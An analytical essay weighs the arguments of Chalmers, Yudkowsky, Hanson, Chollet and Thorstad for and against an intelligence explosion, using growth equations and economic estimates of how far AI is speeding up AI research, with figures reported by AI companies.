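Chalmers, a philosopher, turned the argument into three premises. Each holds only if no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
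3. Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

One of his reasons for the first premise is that natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve a program or a learning method soon after it first works. Sexual reproduction, the ordinary way of producing human intelligence, is different because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

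The third premise carries most of the weight. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let *G*(*x*) be the ability of a system *x*, and let *G*′(*x*) be the ability of the best system that *x* can create. Whenever *a* is more able than *b*, the thesis requires

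*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*)

Suppose people have an ability of 1 and can create a system with an ability of 1.1. That system is 10 per cent more able than people, so the best system it can create must be at least 10 per cent better than the best that people can create, with an ability of at least 1.21. After 49 such generations, ability exceeds 100.

If the thesis fails, the sequence may soon stall. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, with each gain half the last, so ability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers thinks this is less likely, because small differences in ability already seem to make large differences in what people design. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person designs nothing as important. This comparison is weak support, because it doesn't show how much someone 10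 per cent more able than Turing would have added.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the proportionality thesis.

The argument also works for narrower abilities than intelligence. If better programmers can always write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability could explode on its own. Chalmers leaves open whether scientific or political ability would rise with it.

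### How returns determine the speed of growth

The proportionality thesis doesn't say how long a generation takes. If each took a year, 49 generations would take 49 years. Chalmers expects later generations to be quicker because they will run on faster hardware. A simple equation makes the timing explicit:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

Here *A* is ability, *t* is time and *k* sets the initial pace. The returns exponent *p* determines how the speed of improvement depends on ability. When *p* is 1, a system with twice the ability improves twice as fast but has twice as far to go to its next doubling, so every doubling takes the same time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *p*) times as long as the one before.

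If the first doubling takes a year, these are the times for ten doublings, which multiply ability by about 1,000:

| Returns exponent *p* | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years |
| 0.5 | 23 years | 75 years |
| 0 | 512 years | 1,023 years |

Only a *p* above 1 produces a runaway. At 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 years, which nothing real can do. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and Yudkowsky estimates that physics would allow a mind to think at least a million times faster than a human brain. If ability in general could rise by only a factor of a million, the curve would reach that limit after about 7.2 years, so the limit would end the runaway without making it much less dramatic.

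At a *p* of 0.8, ability rises by more each year than the year before, but by a shrinking percentage. If the first doubling took one year, ability would still increase a thousandfold in 20 years, which might be enough for Chalmers's third premise. If the first doubling took 20 years, the same increase would take about 400. Whether to expect superintelligence within decades therefore depends on *k* as well as *p*.

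The value of *p* also depends on how one measures ability. Suppose doubling a chess program's computing power always adds 60 Elo points. Measured in Elo points, returns seem to diminish, because every further 60 points takes twice as much computing power. But Elo ratings are logarithmic. Ignoring draws, 60 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.4, so each doubling raises those odds by the same percentage. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument succeeds on some scales and fails on others, and says the scale should match what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

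### Why Yudkowsky expects a break with the past

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that past growth is a poor guide to the growth of a self-improving AI, because the processes behind past growth, natural selection and the human brain, hardly changed. An AI able to rewrite its own way of thinking could change the process behind its own growth.

His point is easier to see with two graphs, one plotting results against time and the other plotting results against the work that went into them. If the worker never changes, work accumulates steadily and the two graphs have the same shape. But if the results make the worker better, the worker does more work each year, so the graph against time bends upwards even if the graph against work stays the same.

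*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this to computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9, and the third 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. This is the growth equation with *p* equal to 2. Faster chips let the engineers do more thinking per month, and each hour of thinking raises the speed by a fixed percentage, so *A* enters the equation twice.

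Yudkowsky doesn't believe those figures, and concludes only that chips would improve faster than they do with human engineers. That seems right unless something else, such as building factories, limits the pace. But he notes that chip companies have spent exponentially more on research as chips improved. So even if the engineers' brains haven't changed, far more work goes into 18 months of research today than it once did. The inputs to science and the economy have also grown, with more people, schools and tools.

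Much therefore depends on whether improvements get harder to find, and chess programs provide evidence on both sides. Their ratings rise only steadily as computing power grows exponentially. But Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated around 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher while using a fifth of the computing power. The comparison is rough because the ratings came from different sources, though better software clearly made up for having much less computing power.

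### What human evolution can show about redesign

Yudkowsky's main evidence that improvements to minds don't get much harder comes from natural selection. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If each equal gain in intelligence had required ten times as much selection as the one before, the second step would have taken about 32 million years.

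Nobody knows whether the two steps were equal gains. Yudkowsky raises this objection and replies that brain sizes, tools and traces of campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that if returns had diminished sharply, other species should have nearly caught up with humans. Only humans build computers, whereas many species are poisonous and none is far more poisonous than all the rest.

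Selection may also have become stronger. Once early humans competed mainly by outwitting one another, a better brain would have mattered more to survival than it does for a scorpion. The second step could then have involved much more selection in less time. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks returns still can't have diminished severely. A mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears by chance, so the mutations that built the human brain must each have helped their carriers noticeably.

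However, they helped their carriers have children. A slightly cleverer person might have gained far more mates or allies without being able to solve much harder problems. Yudkowsky concedes that this kind of competition can exaggerate the returns. An AI trying to work out how a protein folds gets no extra reward for being slightly cleverer than another AI.

Even if his reading of the fossils is right, it doesn't establish a runaway. He thinks the record is consistent with ability rising in proportion to the total amount of selection. Suppose the same holds for an AI's work on itself, and that it does this work at a rate proportional to its ability. Then d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A*, so *p* is exactly 1 and growth is exponential. A runaway would need returns that increase with the total work. More generally, if ability is proportional to the total work raised to a power *q*,

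*p* = 2 − 1/*q*

so a *q* of 2 gives a *p* of 1.5, while a *q* of 0.5 gives a *p* of 0, or linear growth.

Human evolution is evidence about *q* at most. An intelligence explosion requires that greater ability speeds up self-improvement. Human evolution can't show how ability affects that rate, because being cleverer didn't help early humans produce better mutations.

The value of *q* might also differ for engineers. Yudkowsky argues that they should find each step easier than natural selection did because they can plan several changes together. For instance, people routinely make freely rotating wheels, which have hardly ever evolved. This seems reasonable, but even if each step is easier for engineers, the difficulty can still change at a different rate from one step to the next. Suppose natural selection needs 100 units of effort for one step and 50 for the next, while engineers need 1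 and then 10. The engineers need less effort both times, yet their second step is ten times harder than their first. Yudkowsky sees no particular reason to expect such a pattern. That is fair, but his argument rests on a lack of evidence, and the fossil record stops at human intelligence, where Chalmers's third premise begins.

The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any species that wonders about it will find that it evolved on their planet. Suppose many burglars each have five hours to open five locks that take between ten and a hundred hours on average. The rare burglars who succeed will tend to have spent about an hour on every lock, however hard it was, so their times are a poor measure of the locks' difficulty. Yudkowsky uses a similar example, based on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. He thinks the time from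 *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short to include such an unlikely step, so the bias should mostly affect earlier stages.

For these reasons, evolution supports Chalmers's first premise much better than his third. It shows that a process without foresight can produce human intelligence, but far less about what an intelligent designer could gain by redesigning itself.

### Hanson: progress comes from the whole economy

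Hanson disputes the part of the third premise in which one machine builds its own successor. He opened his debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company, UberTool, that keeps its tools secret and uses them to build better tools until it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, and used Engelbart's team as a real-world example of the approach. Hanson thinks such bursts of improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have changed the growth of the world economy for long.

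If progress requires thousands of small innovations from many people, an AI that outperforms any single researcher still supplies only a few of the innovations needed to build its successor. *A* in the growth equation would then have to describe the whole economy.

Hanson expects this economy to grow quickly. He looked at how growth sped up after the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that another such change could make the economy double between once a week and once a month. He therefore accepts what most people would call an explosion, and mainly denies that it would start in one place and leave everyone else behind.

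Yudkowsky replies that leads stay small only when others can copy the leader. Around the time he was writing, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, partly because China could import knowledge that richer countries already had. Chimpanzees couldn't import human mutations, so the gap between the species widened. An AI company might keep its discoveries secret, or its improvements might not work in anyone else's system.

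Yudkowsky also objects to treating AI as extra workers. Hanson's scenario relied on copying human minds, whereas Yudkowsky expects better-designed minds to matter more than additional ones, because no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. The example shows that quality can matter enormously, but the gap between the species is too large to show how much a 10 per cent improvement would matter.

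Yudkowsky objects to Hanson's use of history because a mind that redesigns itself may not resemble farming or industry in the ways that matter, and because other forecasters have chosen different comparisons and got different answers. He argues that past cases are a good guide to similar cases. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately by recalling last year than by imagining this year's in detail. Hanson replies that untested theories about the distant future are even easier to get wrong.

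The self-rewriting programs built so far fit Hanson's view fairly well. Each one depends on a language model that a large organisation trained with hardware and methods from many others. This could change if a program took over more of that work, depending on how much it could do without the rest of the economy.

### Chollet: intelligence depends on its situation

The AI researcher François Chollet challenges an assumption behind all three premises, that intelligence belongs to a brain or program by itself. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his main points. A brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture, and Chollet thinks the environment is now what limits human intelligence. If so, improving the brain would bring little gain, and the proportionality thesis would fail.

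Mind Matters (2018) quotes him as saying that Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126 and James Watson one of 124, similar to those of many mediocre scientists. Roughly 50,000 living people have an IQ of 170 or more, and he doubts many of them will solve a problem even a tenth as important as Watson's.

This is weaker than it looks. About 650 million people have an IQ between 120 and 140, 13,000 times as many as in the top group. If each person in the top group were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery, the larger group would still make 13 times as many. IQ tests also compare people with one another, so they can't measure what a mind well outside the human range could do.

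MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that large differences in cognitive ability do come with large differences in power over the environment, as between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees raised in human homes showed that a human environment alone doesn't close that gap. Chollet's point still matters for smaller differences, since a gifted person without a school or a laboratory may achieve very little.

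He also argues that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and methods, yet it has advanced at a roughly constant pace despite growing effort. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive improvement is real but says that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. If he is right about science, its returns exponent is at most 0, the bottom row of the table.

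Yudkowsky partly agrees about the facts. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, so researchers should have published nearly three times as many between 1970 and 2010 as in the 40 years before. Yet he doubts that the world changed more in the later period. (Both men have to rely on judgment here, since nobody has an agreed unit of scientific progress.)

He suggests this may be because new researchers contribute less on average as a field grows, for social reasons, or because later problems are harder. A single AI might avoid the social causes, but it would still have to face any harder problems.

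### Thorstad: harder ideas and bottlenecks

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and other defenders haven't justified the growth they assume in the third premise. An online *Summary* of the paper lists five reasons for doubt. The first is that sustained exponential or faster growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinarily good evidence. This seems a fair demand of anyone who is confident that *p* is at least 1, and the analogies with reactors and early humans don't meet it.

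Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first. But harder ideas don't necessarily slow growth down, because the researchers may improve even faster. Suppose each doubling of ability takes *r* times as much research as the last, while the AI doing the research becomes twice as productive. Each doubling then takes *r*/2 times as long as the one before:

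- If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months, and ten take less than four years.
- If *r* is 2, every doubling takes a year.
- If *r* is 3, the second takes 18 months, and ten take about 113 years.

In the growth equation, *p* = 2 − log₂ *r*. Thorstad's objection therefore rules out runaway growth only if the research needed for each doubling grows at least as fast as the AI's productivity.

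Productivity might not keep up with ability, though. A commenter in the forum discussion *rebooting the singularity* points out that two copies of an AI system are identical, so they don't bring different ideas and training to a problem as two people do. If doubling an AI's ability made its research only 1.5 times as productive, growth would slow whenever *r* was above 1.5.

Thorstad also stresses bottlenecks, meaning that the slowest part of a process can limit the whole. Yudkowsky's own scenario for a rapid explosion includes one, since its AI orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which take 72 hours to deliver. If every improvement had to wait for such a delivery, the AI could make no more than about 120 a year, however fast it thought. Its ability would still increase about 100,000-fold in a year if each improvement added 10 per cent, but by about 13 per cent if each added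 0.1 per cent. Growth can't be faster than exponential while the delay and the percentage gain stay the same.

Yudkowsky would reply that, unlike a pile of uranium, an intelligent system looks for ways around obstacles. The system could order many proteins at once, or use a model to reject most candidates without making them. But it would still have to test some proteins to find out where its model was wrong.

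## What measurements of AI research show about compounding

Yudkowsky, Good and their critics mostly had to guess how quickly good ideas run out and how much a better AI would speed up AI research. Economists have since tried to estimate both from records of how much research people did and what it achieved.

### Research in, efficiency out

AI software is a convenient case, because developers need less computation each year to train a model to a given standard. If this year's methods need a third as much as last year's, algorithmic efficiency, *A*, has tripled. Let *R* be research effort, which includes both people and the hardware for their experiments. A standard economic model of research is

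d*A*/d*t* = *cR*^λ *A*^φ

Here *c* is a constant, λ determines how much faster discoveries come when effort rises, and φ determines whether past progress makes the next step easier or harder. If φ is below 1, the same effort produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

It is hard to estimate λ and φ separately, but there is a short cut. If *A* and *R* both grow at steady rates, *g*_A and *g*_R, the equation implies that

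ρ = λ/(1 − φ) = *g*_A/*g*_R

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this ratio the return to research, ρ. If efficiency doubles six times while effort doubles three times, ρ is 2.

Now suppose AI does some of the research, so that each 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises research effort by *h* per cent. The returns exponent in the growth equation is then

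*p* = φ + λ*h* = 1 + λ(*h* − 1/ρ)

With people and hardware fixed, growth speeds up only if *p* is above 1, which means that ρ*h* must be above 1.

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which measured research effort in computer chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. Effort per unit of progress had risen in almost every case they studied. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

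This supports Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't rule out compounding. Chips doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled about four times, so ρ was around 5. If chips had done the research, with *h* equal to 1, each doubling of chips would have doubled the effort available, while the next doubling needed only about 15 per cent more effort. Compounding looks much less promising in the US economy as a whole, where research effort has grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster, which puts ρ well below 1.

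For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. On fixed hardware, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *h* would be about 1 and the outcome would depend on ρ. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) used a range for ρ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If λ is 1, the low end gives a *p* of −0.5, the middle 1.2 and the high end 1.7, so the range includes both runaway growth and growth that soon fades. The two papers aren't independent evidence, because both rely heavily on the same estimates from 2024.

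Even in a well-documented case, ρ can remain unknown. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that each 1 per cent took about 16 hours of work. The total is roughly 5,600 hours, mostly spent on ideas that failed. But ρ depends on whether the last 1 per cent took longer than the first, and we can't tell that from an average.

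### When experiments need hardware

AI experiments need hardware, and a shortage of it can delay research, much as waiting for protein deliveries did in Yudkowsky's scenario. Better thinking can partly make up for the shortage, for instance by picking more promising ideas to test or designing smaller tests. The question is how much hardware better thinking can replace.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a substitution parameter, σ. If *K* is the hardware available for research and *L* is the amount of thinking, by people or by AI, research effort is

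*R* = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight on hardware. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ *L*^(1−γ). The table assumes equal weights and fixed hardware, and gives the resulting increase in research effort:

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
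| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

When σ is below 1, hardware sets a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that software alone could then produce an explosion only if φ were above 1, but in that case a fixed number of human researchers could have produced one without AI. They think that is fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition is that φ + λ exceeds 1, which is equivalent to ρ being above 1 when φ is below 1. Even with a ceiling, there can be a burst of progress, as in the top row, where research effort nearly doubles before hardware stops its growth.

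To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at what AI companies bought as prices changed. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, and a company responds by using 2 per cent more hardware per researcher, σ is 2. They had 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

In their first model, hardware is one general resource and σ is estimated at 2.58, so thinking substitutes easily for hardware. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current AI models. Computation got cheaper, but AI models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Here σ is estimated at −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more thinking without more experiments would add nothing.

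The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also weak. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much hardware went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10 per cent. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. I don't think these estimates should change anyone's view much in either direction.

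### A rough calculation for current AI

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, ask whether there is a self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate keeps rising while human labour, hardware and other outside inputs stay fixed. This happens when ρ*h* > 1. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" in their calculations because people define it in so many ways.

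They don't need to know σ. Instead they split *h* into two parts: how much greater efficiency raises a model's capabilities, and how much greater capabilities raise research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The calculation goes like this:

1. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Staff and hardware for experiments have also roughly tripled, so ρ is about 1.
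2. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, judging by how much a doubling of training computation adds.
3. The loop can sustain itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

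Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point of model capability. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if AI gave no speedup in February 2025, the staff's estimate implies a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

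With these figures, ρ*h* is about 0.56. If λ is 1, *p* is also about 0.56. In that case, if the number of people and the amount of hardware stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about a third longer than the last.

The conclusion is sensitive to the figures that go in. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Putting some of these figures into the same calculation gives these values of ρ*h*:

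| Yearly growth in efficiency | AI doubles productivity | AI quadruples productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10-fold | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the last combination exceeds 1, and there are reasons to doubt it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Speeding up people's tasks also speeds up research by a smaller factor, because research needs hardware too. The table is also based on research effort tripling each year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is now growing faster than the table assumes, ρ is lower.

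The 9 per cent is an average, so the return per point could also have risen recently. Suppose AI doubled productivity over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is probably increasing, so their result is less reliable for the next two years than for the past two.

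Even if the loop passes the threshold, it might not stay above it. If AI can improve only one of two necessary stages of training, progress will speed up only until the other stage limits it. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Better algorithms may also need more hardware to be useful, since evidence suggests that many recent ones help large models much more than small ones. And AI might speed up work that is easy to check, such as making code faster, without getting much better at most of what people want from it.

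However, the calculation leaves out the extra revenue that more capable AI brings in, which its developers can spend on hardware and data. Cunningham and colleagues include these feedback loops in a larger model and expect them to be slower, but haven't yet estimated their strength.

In a note for METR (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, describe its calibration as very loose and meant as a first draft. They are least sure how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more capable. They don't find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

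### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. So far, most of that evidence consists of figures the companies have chosen to publish, which outsiders can't easily check.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and had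 not reached AL5 in any area measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from July's internal messages and other records and sorting them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Using Claude to grade Claude is an obvious weakness, but if the method stayed the same, grading errors alone probably don't explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent.

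The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the 26 per cent of tasks once took 26 per cent of the staff's time, and Claude now does them instantly. By the same arithmetic as for Engelbart's tools, the work as a whole would go only 35 per cent faster. Help with the other tasks could increase the speedup, but people still have to check the results. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it.

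Anthropic's judgment about speed is more cautious than its index might suggest. In September 2026, it reported in a system card (a document that describes a model's abilities and risks) that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. The speed-up could still be substantial, since a lasting 50 per cent increase would fall short of a doubling.

Such judgments can rest on very little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's earlier finding that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. The finding relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative.

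OpenAI has published a chart of its researchers' spending on coding agents. According to Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff gained access to a new model. The chart shows that researchers find the agents worth using, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure progress. If spending keeps climbing and progress doesn't speed up, each dollar is producing less progress.

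Progress doesn't appear to have sped up much since these tools spread. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, argues that an upward bend in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of acceleration. He found that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. Epoch AI, which maintains the ECI, dates a faster trend to early 2024, before coding agents were widely used. Its figures to September 2026 show the best score rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

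Naam's criticism is fair against anyone who claims that a runaway has already begun. It is weaker against predictions of a future runaway, because a feedback loop can strengthen for some time before it shows in the overall trend. In a paper published the same month, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, took that possibility seriously. Some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. Automating longer projects would not necessarily speed up progress, because an AI might complete a six-month project whose result is worth no more than the last one, or wait just as long as people do for hardware.

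### Which results would settle it

The most direct evidence would come from a swap test on AI research, in which a company freezes one training program and one hardware budget, then asks successive models to make the program more efficient. If three generations cut the compute it needs by 10, 20 and 35 per cent, later models would clearly be better at improving that program. To show compounding, the company would also have to show that each model's ability came from improvements the previous model had made, not from a larger training run. None of the models should have seen an improved version of the program beforehand, since a later model might just remember the answers.

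How the gains level off would matter as much as their size. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that agents seem to be taking only the low-hanging fruit. In METR's speedrun experiment, six models started from a highly optimised version, and AI agents' contributions have been small so far. It would favour compounding if each new model got further before its gains levelled off, and count against it if every generation stopped at about the same point regardless of budget.

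Companies could also measure σ more accurately than anyone can from wages and prices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and hardware, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to reduce the cost. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the hardware, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost nothing, the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates would look much closer to the truth.

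For the industry as a whole, the main test is how the percentage growth of efficiency compares with the growth of staff and hardware. If companies ran short of electricity or money and hardware stopped growing, but efficiency still doubled in 8 months, then 7, then 6, that would be strong evidence of a self-sustaining acceleration, especially if the gains also appeared in work that is hard to check. If AI instead came to lead nearly all of the research while hardware kept growing, and each doubling still took 8 months, AI would at most be making up for ideas getting harder to find.
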